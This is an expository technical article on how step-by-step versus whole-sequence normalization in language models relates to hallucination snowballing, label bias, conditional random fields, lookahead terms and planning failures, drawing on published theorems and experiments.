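# Step-by-step normalization and early commitment to false claims in language models

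## Local and global normalization, and what it means to reject one's own claim

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most large models behind today's chatbots are autoregressive, which means they write an answer one small piece at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, scaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Some people suspect that this design makes models commit too early: the first word or two fixes the answer, and the model then generates support for it, whether or not it is true.

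A small case from 2023 shows the behaviour. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model long since replaced, whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 answered that it is not, and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. Both statements are false: 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 comes to 9685. Asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered that it is not. The same model had produced a claim in one context and its denial in another. (Words like "claim" and "reject" describe outputs here. Nothing turns on whether a model believes anything.)

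### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. They come from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). From the prompt and whatever the model has already written, the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if the only candidates were "Yes", "No" and "The", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Their sum is about 11.11, so the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then adds one token to the text and repeats the process.

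This is local normalization. Write x for the prompt and y for an answer of n tokens. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the scores of the answer's tokens, each given everything before it, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the sums of exponentials at those steps. The probability of the complete answer is a product of ratios:

L(y | x) = (exp s₁ / Z₁) × (exp s₂ / Z₂) × … × (exp sₙ / Zₙ)

Global normalization gives the complete answer a single score, S(x, y), and divides once:

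G(y | x) = exp S(x, y) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of exp S(x, y′) over every possible answer y′ to the prompt. Models of this kind are called energy-based models. The term comes from physics, and the energy is the score with its sign reversed. Dai and Du (2026) use these models as a common framework for most of the field in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*.

*Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (Andor, Alberti and colleagues, 2016) compares the two formulas for programs that parse sentences. The comparison is easiest to read if S is the sum s₁ + … + sₙ, because L and G then have the same numerator and differ only in their denominators. The denominator in L is Z₁ × … × Zₙ, which depends on the path the answer takes, while the denominator in G is the same for every answer to the prompt.

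Under local normalization, the probabilities of the possible next tokens still sum to one after a bad start such as "No, 9677 can be factored into", even if every token has a very low score. A uniformly low set of scores cancels in the division. Under global normalization, the low scores stay in the numerator and reduce the probability of every answer that begins this way.

A locally normalized model can also penalize a token for leading to bad continuations, but it has to do so in advance, when it scores the word "No". *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that, to reproduce a whole-sequence model, each next-token score must equal the token's immediate score plus a lookahead term, which is the logarithm of the summed, exponentiated scores of all possible continuations. The network never computes that sum and has to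 learn an approximation from examples. Dai and Du point out that this can require a far more flexible network than the whole-sequence score would.

People accept this burden because local normalization takes far less computation. With a vocabulary of V tokens, local normalization of an n-token answer takes about n × V terms, while the global sum takes Vⁿ. For V = 50,000 and n = 20, that is one million terms against roughly 9.5 × 10⁹³, by Hydari and Iqbal's count of the possible sequences. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares the two to the same debt on different payment plans. Comparing two given answers under a global model takes little computation, since Z(x) cancels from their ratio. Drawing a new answer usually takes a long random walk through candidate texts, and training requires approximations. Andor and colleagues, for example, summed over a short list of promising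 candidates instead of the full set.

### Choosing tokens, and learning the scores

To produce text from a model's probabilities, a decoding rule has to pick the tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this choice as throwing a dart at a line of unit length, cut into one piece per token.

Sampling picks each token with the probability the model assigns it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and Zhang and colleagues used it for their main experiments. Temperature sampling divides every score by a number T before the softmax at each step, then samples from the resulting probabilities. Values of T below one shift probability toward the more likely tokens. At T = 1/2, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. As T approaches zero, the procedure turns into greedy decoding.

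Beam search keeps several partial answers, say five. It extends each by every candidate token and keeps the five most probable results. A beginning that looked second-best can therefore still lead to the final answer, provided it stays among the five.

The scores come from training, usually by teacher forcing, which feeds the model a correct text and adjusts the network to raise the probability of each token given the correct tokens before it. When the model later writes an answer, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, including any errors. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

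A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, often because the prompt ends with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". In the 9677 exchange, the model instead gave its verdict first and then the supporting arithmetic.

### Three tests of endorsement

The statement that a model "would not endorse" its own answer if it judged the answer as a whole has at least three meanings, each corresponding to a different test.

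- **The probability test** stays within one model and one prompt. The answer fails if some other complete answer has a higher probability.
- **The fresh-session test** puts the claim to the same model in a new conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did with the number 13. The claim fails if the model rejects it.
- **The retraining test** compares two models. The claim fails if a model trained on whole sequences would give it less probability.

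In a toy model, choosing the most probable word at each step can miss the most probable complete answer. Asked whether 9677 is prime, the model begins with "No" with probability 0.6 and with "Yes" with probability 0.4. After "Yes" it always writes the same sentence. After "No" it chooses evenly among six false factorizations, one of which is 13 × 745. Each complete "No" answer therefore has probability 0.10, and the complete "Yes" answer has probability 0.40. Greedy decoding starts with "No" and produces an answer a quarter as probable as the "Yes" answer.

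So the answer fails the probability test. But the six "No" answers still have a total probability of 0.6, so if we counted verdicts and ignored wording, we would conclude that the model does not reject its "No".

Lowering the temperature to 1/2 makes the toy model worse by raising "No" to 0.69. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers and normalizing once instead raises "Yes" to 0.73. The result is called a power distribution. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) states that, in general, power distributions favour tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations, while low temperature favours tokens that lead to many improbable ones.

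These numbers don't determine how the toy model would answer "Is 13 a factor of 9677?", because that is a different prompt with its own distribution. If the model answers yes, the claim passes the fresh-session test even though it failed the probability test. Conversely, if 13 × 745 alone replaces the six factorizations, the false answer becomes the most probable one, at 0.6, but the model could still deny in a new session that 13 is a factor. GPT-4 may have been in that position. Zhang and colleagues had no access to its output probabilities, so they could show that it rejected a claim in a fresh session, but not how its complete answers ranked by probability.

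Global normalization would not remove this kind of inconsistency by itself, because Z(x) sums over the answers to a single prompt and does not constrain the answers to other prompts.

The retraining test compares the toy model with a whole-sequence model trained on the same data. If both models fit the data perfectly, both give the 13 × 745 answer a probability of 0.10, so the answer passes the retraining test but still fails the probability test. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model have the same best attainable fit when nothing restricts the functions they can learn.

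Restricted models can disagree, and *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) gives a small example. The training data are "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and the ungrammatical "Alice like tea". The test sentences are two unseen ones, "Alice likes tea" and "Tom like tea". A step-by-step model that looks only at the previous word gives both the same probability. In the training data, "tea" always follows both "likes" and "like", so the wrong verb doesn't make "tea" any less probable. A globally normalized model built on similar word-pair features gives "Alice likes tea" a log-probability of −7.06 and "Tom like tea" −7.79, which makes the grammatical sentence about twice as probable.

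The example is weaker evidence against local normalization than it looks. The chain rule of probability lets us rewrite the global model's distribution as a table of next-word probabilities, and a step-by-step model using that table would rate "Alice likes tea" as more probable by the same margin. The example's two models differ in how they generalize from three sentences. Ou also cautions that the size of the effect depends on the data and model.

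### Four candidate causes

When a model makes a false claim that fails one of these tests, local normalization is one possible cause. The model assigns a total probability of 1 to the continuations of a bad beginning, and it has not learned the lookahead term that would have made that beginning less likely. Evidence for this explanation has to come from comparisons that change the normalization and little else. Theorems can provide it by showing what step-by-step models cannot represent under given restrictions. The best-known theorem concerns label bias, a weakness in revising early decisions when later input counts against them. Experiments can also provide it by comparing two models with the same data and comparable networks, one normalized per step and the other per sequence.

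Another possibility is that the model's distribution is fine but the decoder does not look far enough ahead. This happens in the toy model, where the decoder misses the best complete answer even though it was available. One can test this by keeping the model and changing the decoding rule. If beam search or sampling from a power distribution removes the false answer, retraining is unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues considered beam search for GPT-4 but could not try it because OpenAI's interface did not support it.

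Another explanation is that the model conditions on its own errors. Once "No" is in the context, a model trained to continue text coherently will tend to give reasons for "No". Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation and suspect that exposure bias is the cause. A clean test is to plant an error in the context, or remove one, and measure whether later errors become more or less frequent.

Self-conditioning is the claim that a model's error rate rises after it makes a mistake. The fact that long answers go wrong more often is poor evidence for this, because the same would happen with a constant error rate. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the standard calculation. With a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

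Writers often conflate these causes. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* lists both exposure bias and choosing tokens one at a time without lookahead as drawbacks of local normalization. Ou attributes label bias to the model and exposure bias to its training. This division is more useful because one can change the training without changing the softmax. Miranda goes further, treating claims about compounding errors and claims about the drawbacks of normalization as independent, and calls conflating them "the most common confusion" in discussions of energy-based models.

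The last candidate explanation is missing knowledge or poor training incentives. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) lists outdated or false training data as a cause of hallucination separate from snowballing. The two false statements in the 9677 exchange probably need different explanations. Zhang and colleagues argue, on standard assumptions in complexity theory, that a transformer (the network design behind GPT-4) cannot test a sufficiently large number for primality in the single step before its first token. If 9677 is large enough for the argument to apply, the opening "No" was close to a guess, and changing the normalization would not have provided the missing computation. Missing knowledge probably does not explain the false factorization, because GPT-4 could tell in a separate session that 13 is not a factor. Asking about each claim in a separate session helps distinguish ignorance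 from the other causes, although a model can also answer the separate question wrongly for other reasons.

Testing the role of incentives requires experiments that change only the training. Zhang and colleagues propose fine-tuning on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by a retraction and then the right solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan ran an experiment of this general type on a simple puzzle, in which the model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a marked endpoint. Under teacher forcing, the models always saw the correct path so far, so they learned to read the next node off the list of edges and never learned which branch to take at the start. Training the same kind of model to predict several future tokens at once, without showing it the correct path so far, overcame the failure in some settings.

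## When step-by-step normalization provably loses information

Bottou's 1991 doctoral thesis on speech recognition, *Une Approche théorique de l'Apprentissage Connexionniste*, described a flaw that local normalization causes in systems that score a whole sequence by multiplying step-by-step probabilities. *Structured Learning Systems*, Bottou's later account of this work, credits Chris Burges and John Denker with solving the problem in 1994.

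Bottou and Le Cun (2005), in *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition*, explain the flaw with a machine that reads the amounts on bank checks. To find where one character ends and the next begins, it tries many ways of cutting up the image and passes each piece to a character recognizer. A bad cut produces a piece that is not a character, but a recognizer whose probabilities always sum to one over the possible characters cannot indicate this. The solution was to have each component output unnormalized scores, to combine these as if they were probabilities, and to normalize once at the end. Banks in the United States began using such a check reader in June 1996, and it went on to read millions of checks a month.

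### Why a state with few exits ignores the evidence

Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira named this flaw "label bias" in *Conditional Random Fields* (2001). They were working on tagging, where a program assigns a label to each symbol in a sequence, such as a part of speech to each word. One common type of tagger, the maximum-entropy Markov model, computed the probability of each possible next label from the previous label and the input, normalizing over the next labels.

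We can picture such a tagger as a network of states joined by arrows that carry probability. All the probability that enters a state must leave it, which Bottou called "conservation of score mass". The current input symbol can affect how the state divides this probability among its outgoing arrows, but not how much it passes on. If there is only one outgoing arrow, all the probability follows it, whatever the symbol is.

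Lafferty and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has to tell "rib" from "rob". Two paths leave the start, one for each word, and both begin with the letter r. Suppose that "rob" makes up 60% of the training examples. After reading r, the model puts 0.6 on the "rob" path and 0.4 on the "rib" path. The next letter is i, which should rule out "rob", but each path has only one exit at this point, so the model multiplies both numbers by 1. It ends with 0.6 for "rob" and 0.4 for "rib", the same result it would have reached if the letter had been o.

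They also tested this on artificial data from a noisy version of the network, in which each state produced its proper letter with probability 29/32. In a typical run with 2,000 training and 500 test samples, the maximum-entropy Markov model had an error rate of 42%, compared with 4.6% for a globally normalized model with the same states and the same kind of input features.

States with a single exit are the extreme case. *The Label Bias Problem* (Hannun, 2019) compares states with four exits, two exits and one exit, all of which ignore the input and divide their probability evenly among their exits. A path through the four-exit state loses three quarters of its probability, while a path through the one-exit state loses none, so the model prefers the one-exit path even though nothing in the input supports it. A path's probability never increases as the path gets longer, so strong new evidence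 for a path can prevent a further loss but cannot restore what the path lost earlier.

The algebra shows which information disappears. Suppose the score of a next label is f + g, where f depends on the label and g depends only on the previous label and the current symbol. A low g means that this symbol is a surprise at this point. After the softmax, the probability of the label is

exp(f + g) / Σ exp(f′ + g) = exp f / Σ exp f′

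where the sum runs over all possible next labels and f′ is the value of f for each. The factor exp g appears in every term and cancels. Hannun attributes this observation to Denker and Burges, and gives an invented example in which a tagger has rarely seen a sentence start with "cat". For the fragment "cat sat", it scores "cat" as an article at 5 and as a noun at 3, both very low next to the 100 it gives "the" as an article. The softmax turns 5 and 3 into about 0.9 and 0.1, just as it would turn 102 and 100 into about 0.9 and 0.1. The wrong tagging, article then noun, ends up with a probability of 0.27, and the right one, noun then verb, with 0.1. If we add up the raw scores instead, the wrong tagging gets 26 and the right one 103.

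### Conditional random fields

According to Lafferty and colleagues, Bottou's thesis discussed two solutions. The first is to restructure the network so that it branches only when a distinguishing symbol arrives. For "rib" and "rob", this means merging the two states after r. This is not always possible, and when it is, the number of states can explode. The second is to start with every state connected to every other and let training find the structure, which discards what the designer already knew about the problem.

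Lafferty and colleagues instead proposed conditional random fields, which are globally normalized models of the labels given the input. In the simplest form, the labels form a chain, and the score of a complete labelling is a weighted sum of features. Some features depend on a pair of neighbouring labels, and others on a single label and the input. Because the only division is by Z(x), a step can raise or lower the probability of a path, so the vowel in "rib" can affect that probability much more than the uninformative r does.

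For a chain, an algorithm can compute Z(x) without listing every labelling. Each feature involves at most two neighbouring labels, so the algorithm can work along the sequence and keep one running total per label. Hannun estimates that this takes about c² × T operations for c labels and T symbols, against c × T for local normalization. With 45 part-of-speech tags and a sentence of 20 words, that is 40,500 operations against 900. In a large language model, each token's score can depend on all the tokens before it, so there is no comparable way to merge paths, and the sum over all answers is infeasible to compute.

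### The theorem and its example

These examples leave open whether a better-designed local model could avoid the problem. Smith and Johnson (2007), in *Weighted and Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars Are Equally Expressive*, proved that maximum-entropy Markov models cannot. They credit Michael Collins with pointing out the kind of example behind the proof. Andor, Collins and colleagues later published a more general version, in which each score can use all the earlier labels, not just the last one.

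The theorem is about two families of models that map an input x₁ … xₙ to labels d₁ … dₙ. In both families, the score of label dᵢ may be any function of the labels so far and the first i input symbols, but not of later symbols. One family normalizes these scores at each step, and the other normalizes once per input. The theorem is that the locally normalized family can express strictly fewer conditional distributions than the globally normalized one.

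The short half of the proof shows that a global model can represent any distribution that a local model can. Given any local model, we can build a global model whose scores are the logarithms of the local model's step-by-step probabilities. The local model's probabilities for all labellings already sum to one, so Z(x) = 1 and the two models agree.

For the other half, we need a distribution that only a global model can express. Suppose the data contain just two tagged sentences:

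- input a b c, with the tags A B C
- input a b e, with the tags A D E

The symbol b is ambiguous, like a word that could be a noun or a verb. Its tag is B if c follows and D if e follows.

A local model has to divide its probability between B and D when it has seen only "a b". The probability it gives the first correct tagging is

p(A B C | a b c) = p(A | a) × p(B | A, a b) × p(C | A B, a b c)

which cannot exceed the middle factor, p(B | A, a b). In the same way, p(A D E | a b e) cannot exceed p(D | A, a b). These two middle factors belong to the same softmax, since the tags and symbols so far are identical, so they sum to at most 1. The probabilities of the two correct taggings therefore also sum to at most 1. The model can give each of them 0.5, or favour one at the expense of the other, but it cannot be confident and right on both inputs.

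A global model can, even with very simple scores. Andor and colleagues give a tagging α points for each pair of neighbouring tags that occurs in the data, and another α for each symbol that has a tag it has in the data. On the input a b c, some of the totals are:

| Tagging of a b c | Tag pairs found in the data | Symbol–tag pairs found in the data | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 2 | 3 | 5α |
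| A D E | 2 | 2 | 4α |
| A D C | 1 | 3 | 4α |
| A B E | 1 | 2 | 3α |

Only A B C scores 5α. With five tags, there are 124 other taggings, each scoring at most 4α. At α = 10, the probability of A B C is therefore at least 1 / (1 + 124 × e⁻¹⁰), which is more than 0.99. The same argument applies to A D E on the input a b e. The two probabilities sum to nearly 2, which no local model under the same restriction can match.

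When the third symbol is c, the exponentiated scores for the third tag add up to about e²ᵅ after A B, but only to about 2eᵅ after A D. The global model keeps this gap, so the path through D loses almost all its probability. A local model divides each set of scores by its own total, which makes both totals 1 and removes the gap. It therefore gives B the same probability whether the third symbol is c or e. Ou describes this effect as an assumption that, given the input so far, earlier labels are independent of later input.

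Better search does not fix this, because the model can give a wrong tagging a higher probability than the correct one. Suppose nine tenths of the training sentences are a b e. The best-fitting local model then gives B a probability of 0.1 and D a probability of 0.9. On the input a b c, the correct tagging gets at most 0.1. Even if the model spreads the remaining 0.9 evenly over the five possible tags after A D, each of those wrong taggings gets 0.18, so a decoder that checked every tagging would still return a wrong one.

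### Lookahead, full input and joint models

Letting the model look ahead a fixed number of symbols doesn't solve the problem in general. One symbol is enough for the example, because the model then has c or e as input before it has to tag b, but repeating the b makes any fixed lookahead too short. For a lookahead of two symbols, take the inputs a b b b c and a b b b e, with the tags A B B B C and A D D D E. At the first b, the model's input is "a b b b" in both cases, so it has to divide its probability as before. For k symbols of lookahead, k + 1 copies of b are enough. Smith and Johnson prove a similar result and add that looking back at earlier symbols doesn't help either.

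Access to the entire input does help, because the model can then use separate softmaxes to tag the first b when the input ends in c and when it ends in e. B can get a probability near 1 in one case and D in the other. The chain rule guarantees that this works for any distribution over labels, as long as the scores can be any function of the whole input.

Joint models avoid this loss in another way, by assigning probabilities to the input and the labels together instead of taking the input as given. The classic case is the hidden Markov model, which moves from label to label and generates a symbol at each one. It normalizes every step locally, yet it labels the example correctly. Suppose it moves from A to B or D with probability 0.5 each, then always from B to C and from D to E. A always generates a, B and D always generate b, C always generates c, and E always generates e. The joint probability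 of the input a b c and the labels A B C is then 0.5. For the same input and the labels A D E, it is 0, because E never generates c. Dividing by the total probability of the input, which is also 0.5, gives A B C a probability of 1 given the input.

A hidden Markov model predicts the symbols as well as the labels, so a path through a state where c is improbable becomes less probable when c appears. A maximum-entropy Markov model predicts only the next label. Smith and Johnson prove that hidden Markov models can express exactly the same conditional distributions as globally normalized chains with the same features, and that the same holds for probabilistic and weighted context-free grammars. The loss therefore comes from combining local normalization with conditioning on an input that the model has only partly seen, not from local normalization alone.

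For the same reason, the theorem does not cover the "Tom likes tea" example. Ou presents it as a case of label bias, but the models in it have no separate input to condition on.

### Input still to arrive, and text still to be written

The theorem's condition does hold in live speech recognition, where a program has to transcribe each word shortly after the speaker says it. In *Global Normalization for Streaming Speech Recognition in a Modular Framework*, Variani, Wu and colleagues (2022) show that even an ideally trained, locally normalized recognizer can at best match the true probability of each label given the audio so far. The product of these probabilities is generally not the true probability of the transcript given the whole recording. They report that global normalization removes more than half of the gap in word errors between live and offline recognition on one standard dataset.

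"Label bias" has a second meaning that the theorem doesn't cover. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, use it for a problem that can arise even when the model sees the full input. If training takes beam search into account, a locally normalized model may have difficulty learning to drop a bad partial answer, because the answer's possible continuations still have probabilities that sum to one, and they compete for places in the beam. This problem comes from approximate search, and they note that it disappears when the search is exact.

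Unlike a live transcriber, a chatbot answering a typed question has the whole input before it starts. GPT-4 had all four digits of 9677 in its context when it began its answer. It wrote the factors 13 and 745 later, but these were its own output, not new input like the c or e that settles the tag of b. The theorem concerns input the model has not yet received, so it does not limit how accurately a model's first word can reflect facts the model has yet to write.

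## Why the theorem stops applying when the model reads the whole prompt

The label bias theorem does not apply to a chatbot that has read the whole prompt. In that case, the chain rule of probability gives the opposite result, that step-by-step normalization can reproduce any distribution over complete answers.

### From complete answers to next tokens

Take any distribution over the complete answers to a prompt, whether it comes from a whole-sequence model or from human writers. For each possible beginning of an answer, add up the probabilities of all the complete answers that start that way, and call the total P(beginning). The probability of the next token is then a ratio:

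p(token | beginning) = P(beginning + token) / P(beginning)

For an answer of n tokens, the last of which marks the end, the product of these ratios is

P(y₁) × P(y₁y₂)/P(y₁) × … × P(y₁…yₙ)/P(y₁…yₙ₋₁) = P(y₁…yₙ)

Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves the probability of the complete answer.

In the toy model of the 9677 question, "No" has a probability of 0.6 and the complete answer with 13 × 745 has a probability of 0.10, so the probability of 13 × 745 after "No" is 0.10 / 0.6, or one sixth. A program that draws "No" and then 13 × 745 with these probabilities produces the complete answer one time in ten, which matches its probability in the whole-answer distribution.

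Sampling at temperature 1 therefore draws exactly from the model's own whole-sequence distribution. A globally normalized model with the same distribution would give the same answers equally often, including the false ones. (At lower temperatures this no longer holds, because the decoder sharpens each ratio separately.)

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) uses a geometric version of the same ratios. If we list all possible answers in alphabetical order and give each a segment of a line whose length equals its probability, answers with the same beginning form one continuous stretch, which narrows with each new token. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that estimates each next-token distribution from unfinished texts. That method risks adding a constant error at every token, while a single consistent distribution over complete outputs incurs its error only once.

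The chain rule helps with sampling an answer but not with finding the most probable one. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that a model's most probable complete answer can be hard to find even when its next-token probabilities are quick to compute. Sampling answers that must meet some condition as a whole can also be hard.

### How a next-token score takes in the future

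Blondel and colleagues express the equivalence in terms of scores, which makes it clearer what a network has to learn. Write c for the text so far, meaning the prompt and any tokens already written, and a for a candidate next token. A whole-sequence model gives the token an immediate score r(c, a), and the score of an answer is the sum of these. The matching step-by-step model needs the score

q(c, a) = r(c, a) + V(c + a)

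where V(c + a) is the lookahead term: the logarithm of the sum of exp q over all tokens that could follow a. (V no longer stands for the size of the vocabulary.) For a token that ends the answer, q is simply r. If the whole-sequence score doesn't break down into token scores, we can assign all of it to the end token. Every earlier score then consists of lookahead alone.

The lookahead terms V cancel every factor of the path-dependent denominator Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ except Z₁. At each point, exp V equals the softmax denominator, so adding V to the scores puts Z₂ × … × Zₙ into the numerator. The remaining factor, Z₁, is the same for every answer to the prompt and equals the global sum Z(x).

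The formula for q is a case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn reward. The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. The soft version replaces the value of the best continuation with a logarithmic sum over all continuations, in which good ones count most. In a language model, the actions are tokens and the state is the text so far. Text only gets longer, so no state recurs, and a single pass from the last token back to the first solves the equation exactly. However, that pass has to visit every possible text, so the computation required grows exponentially with length. Converting q to r takes little computation.

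Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots. After a model has learned to predict text, they commonly train it further with rewards based on its complete answers and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Blondel and colleagues note that the ideal outcome of this training is an energy-based model. This ideal model multiplies the original probability of each complete answer by the exponential of that answer's reward, then normalizes once. Developers cannot sample from it directly, so they train a step-by-step model to approximate it.

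### An example with two opening words

Suppose a model can begin an answer with "Yes" or "No", and both words have the same immediate score. Each word has two possible continuations, with weights (exponentiated scores) of 1 and 1 after "Yes" and 5 and 1 after "No". The weights add up to 8, so a whole-sequence model gives the "Yes" answers a total probability of 2/8, or 25%.

A step-by-step model gets the same result if it includes the lookahead terms. These are log 2 for "Yes" and log 6 for "No", and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 2/8 and 6/8. Without them, the two opening words have equal scores and get 50% each.

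| Complete answer | Weight | Probability with lookahead | Probability without lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", first continuation | 1 | 12.5% | 25% |
| "Yes", second continuation | 1 | 12.5% | 25% |
| "No", first continuation | 5 | 62.5% | 41.7% |
| "No", second continuation | 1 | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Omitting the lookahead doubles the probability of every "Yes" answer, and nothing later in the answer can correct this. After "Yes", the next softmax gives each continuation 50%, and would do so even if both weights were a thousand times smaller. This looks much like label bias, in which a state passes all its probability to its continuations, however poor they are.

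The cause is different, though. In a tagger with label bias, no choice of scores can help, because the tagger has not yet read the symbol that determines the right label. Here the right scores exist, but the network has failed to learn them. This failure can also be partial. A network that has learned half of the difference between the two lookahead terms would give "Yes" a probability of about 37%.

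### What training can reach

A network can learn the lookahead term without adding up continuations, because the sum appears in the training data as the frequency of each first word. If we draw training answers from the correct distribution in the table, a quarter of them begin with "Yes". A model that learns to predict first words accurately will therefore give "Yes" a probability of 25%, the value the lookahead term produces.

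Blondel and colleagues prove the general version of the equal-fit result. For any distribution of prompts and answers, the lowest average loss under teacher forcing equals the lowest that a whole-sequence model can reach. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer. Applying the formula for q to the best whole-sequence scores also gives the best next-token scores. The proof assumes that both models can represent any function and that training finds the minimum.

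For imperfect scores, they prove a bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same answer:

KL ≤ 2T × (largest error in any next-token score)

Here T is the maximum length of an answer. An error of at most ε in the scores causes a divergence of at most 2ε in a single softmax, and the divergences at successive tokens add up. For an answer of 200 tokens with every score accurate to 0.01, the bound is 4. This bound is weak because it allows the two models' probabilities to differ by a typical factor of e⁴, or about 55. But the largest error is taken over every possible text, including gibberish that the model would almost never write, so the actual divergence can be far smaller. The paper also shows that some transformer can make the error as small as we like, but the proof relies on a result that requires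 a network whose internal width grows with the vocabulary.

The experiments testing the theory used very small transformers, trained on sequence spaces small enough to compute the global sum exactly. One space had a vocabulary of 8 tokens and sequences of length 4, giving 4,096 sequences, and the other had 4 tokens and length 8, giving 65,536. The step-by-step model could attend only to earlier tokens, while the energy-based model saw the whole sequence and gave it one score. Each space was tested with a network of 3,633 parameters, fewer than the number of sequences, and one of 76,609, which is more.

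Both kinds of model converged to the same loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. The step-by-step model was slightly less sensitive to the learning rate. Its scores also approached the energy-based model's scores plus the lookahead terms, except on a data distribution that put nearly all its probability on one sequence. There only the probabilities matched, because very different scores can all give a probability close to 1.

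The experiment shows that ordinary training can find the lookahead term in a small case. It doesn't show which kind of model generalizes better, because the researchers computed the loss over every possible sequence, which left none unseen to test. The artificial data also contained nothing like a question whose answer takes many steps of computation.

### When the lookahead is hard to compute

The equivalence does not establish how hard the lookahead term is to compute. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step network must compute it from the text so far, while a whole-sequence network receives the finished answer as input.

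This difference can be enormous, as Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved with an example from logic. They consider strings made of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values for its variables. A string is valid if the values make the formula true. For instance, the formula might be

(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

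and the values 1101, which satisfy it because A₁ is true. Valid strings get a positive weight that depends only on their length, and invalid strings get zero.

It is easy to score a complete string by substituting the values into the formula and checking the result, but predicting the first value can be hard. For any formula F, we can build the new formula "A₁ is false, or F holds for the remaining variables". The new formula always has solutions with A₁ false, but it has solutions with A₁ true exactly when F has a solution. So a model that can tell whether the next symbol after the new formula could be 1 can also tell whether F has a solution. Deciding this is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in all cases.

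Lin and colleagues conclude that no autoregressive model can fit this distribution unless its running time or number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string. More data or computation during training doesn't help. A model within these limits can't even approximate the next-symbol probabilities to within a constant factor. Since a softmax never gives a symbol a probability of exactly zero, such a model must also rank some invalid string at least as high as a valid one. These results assume, as is widely believed but unproven, that problems like satisfiability have no fast solution even with a polynomial amount of precomputed advice.

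Global normalization avoids the limit on representation but doesn't make sampling easy. An energy-based model can score the strings correctly with a small, fast program, yet drawing a valid string still requires searching for values that satisfy the formula.

Lin and colleagues discuss another way around the limit, letting an autoregressive model write intermediate symbols that are not part of the answer. These symbols add power only if they come before the answer. GPT-4's factors for 9677 came after its verdict, so they could not contribute to it. The primality question is structured like the logic example, since checking 13 × 745 takes one multiplication, while getting the opening word right requires determining whether any factors exist. But primality has a known polynomial-time test, so this theorem does not apply to it.

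It is unclear how often ordinary text poses such problems. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (Du, Mei and Eisner, 2023) calls the hard distributions artificial, but argues that language is goal-directed, so a speaker's next word can be difficult to predict without knowing what the whole utterance is for. Their transformer samples several continuations from an ordinary language model before each token and takes them into account. On 50 logical formulas, a version with three ordinary layers and one lookahead layer had a loss per token of 0.476, the same as an ordinary five-layer transformer, while an ordinary three-layer transformer had a loss of 0.489. On some other tasks, the gain seemed to come from the extra computation, and the content of the sampled continuations made little difference.

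### Whether teacher forcing teaches planning

A lookahead term can also be easy to compute but hard to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed their star-shaped graphs to show this. The only difficult token is the first node after the centre, which determines which arm the path follows. In the formula for q, only one branch has continuations that reach the endpoint, so the first choice depends entirely on lookahead.

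They trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about one divided by the number of arms, which is what a model without the lookahead term would get by guessing. With two arms, that is about 50%, as in the "Yes" and "No" example.

To find out what the models had learned, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first node and let them continue. The models nearly always followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the marked endpoint. They were only reading each next node off the list of edges. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

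Once a model has learned the cheat, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn to predict the first. It has to learn the complete search from a single token that is either right or wrong. If the search takes five steps and each has ten candidate operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and the model gets no credit for a partly correct one. Writing the path in reverse, from the endpoint to the centre, removes the difficulty because each node then has only one predecessor. Models trained this way solved the task even when trained from scratch.

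Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that the chain rule guarantees that a suitable next-token model exists, but they object that teacher forcing may not find it. Blondel and colleagues reply that the minimum of the teacher-forcing loss includes the lookahead term, so the problem must be in reaching the minimum, not in the objective. They think *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) supports this, because they read it as tracing the failure to spurious patterns that models learn when supervision is weak.

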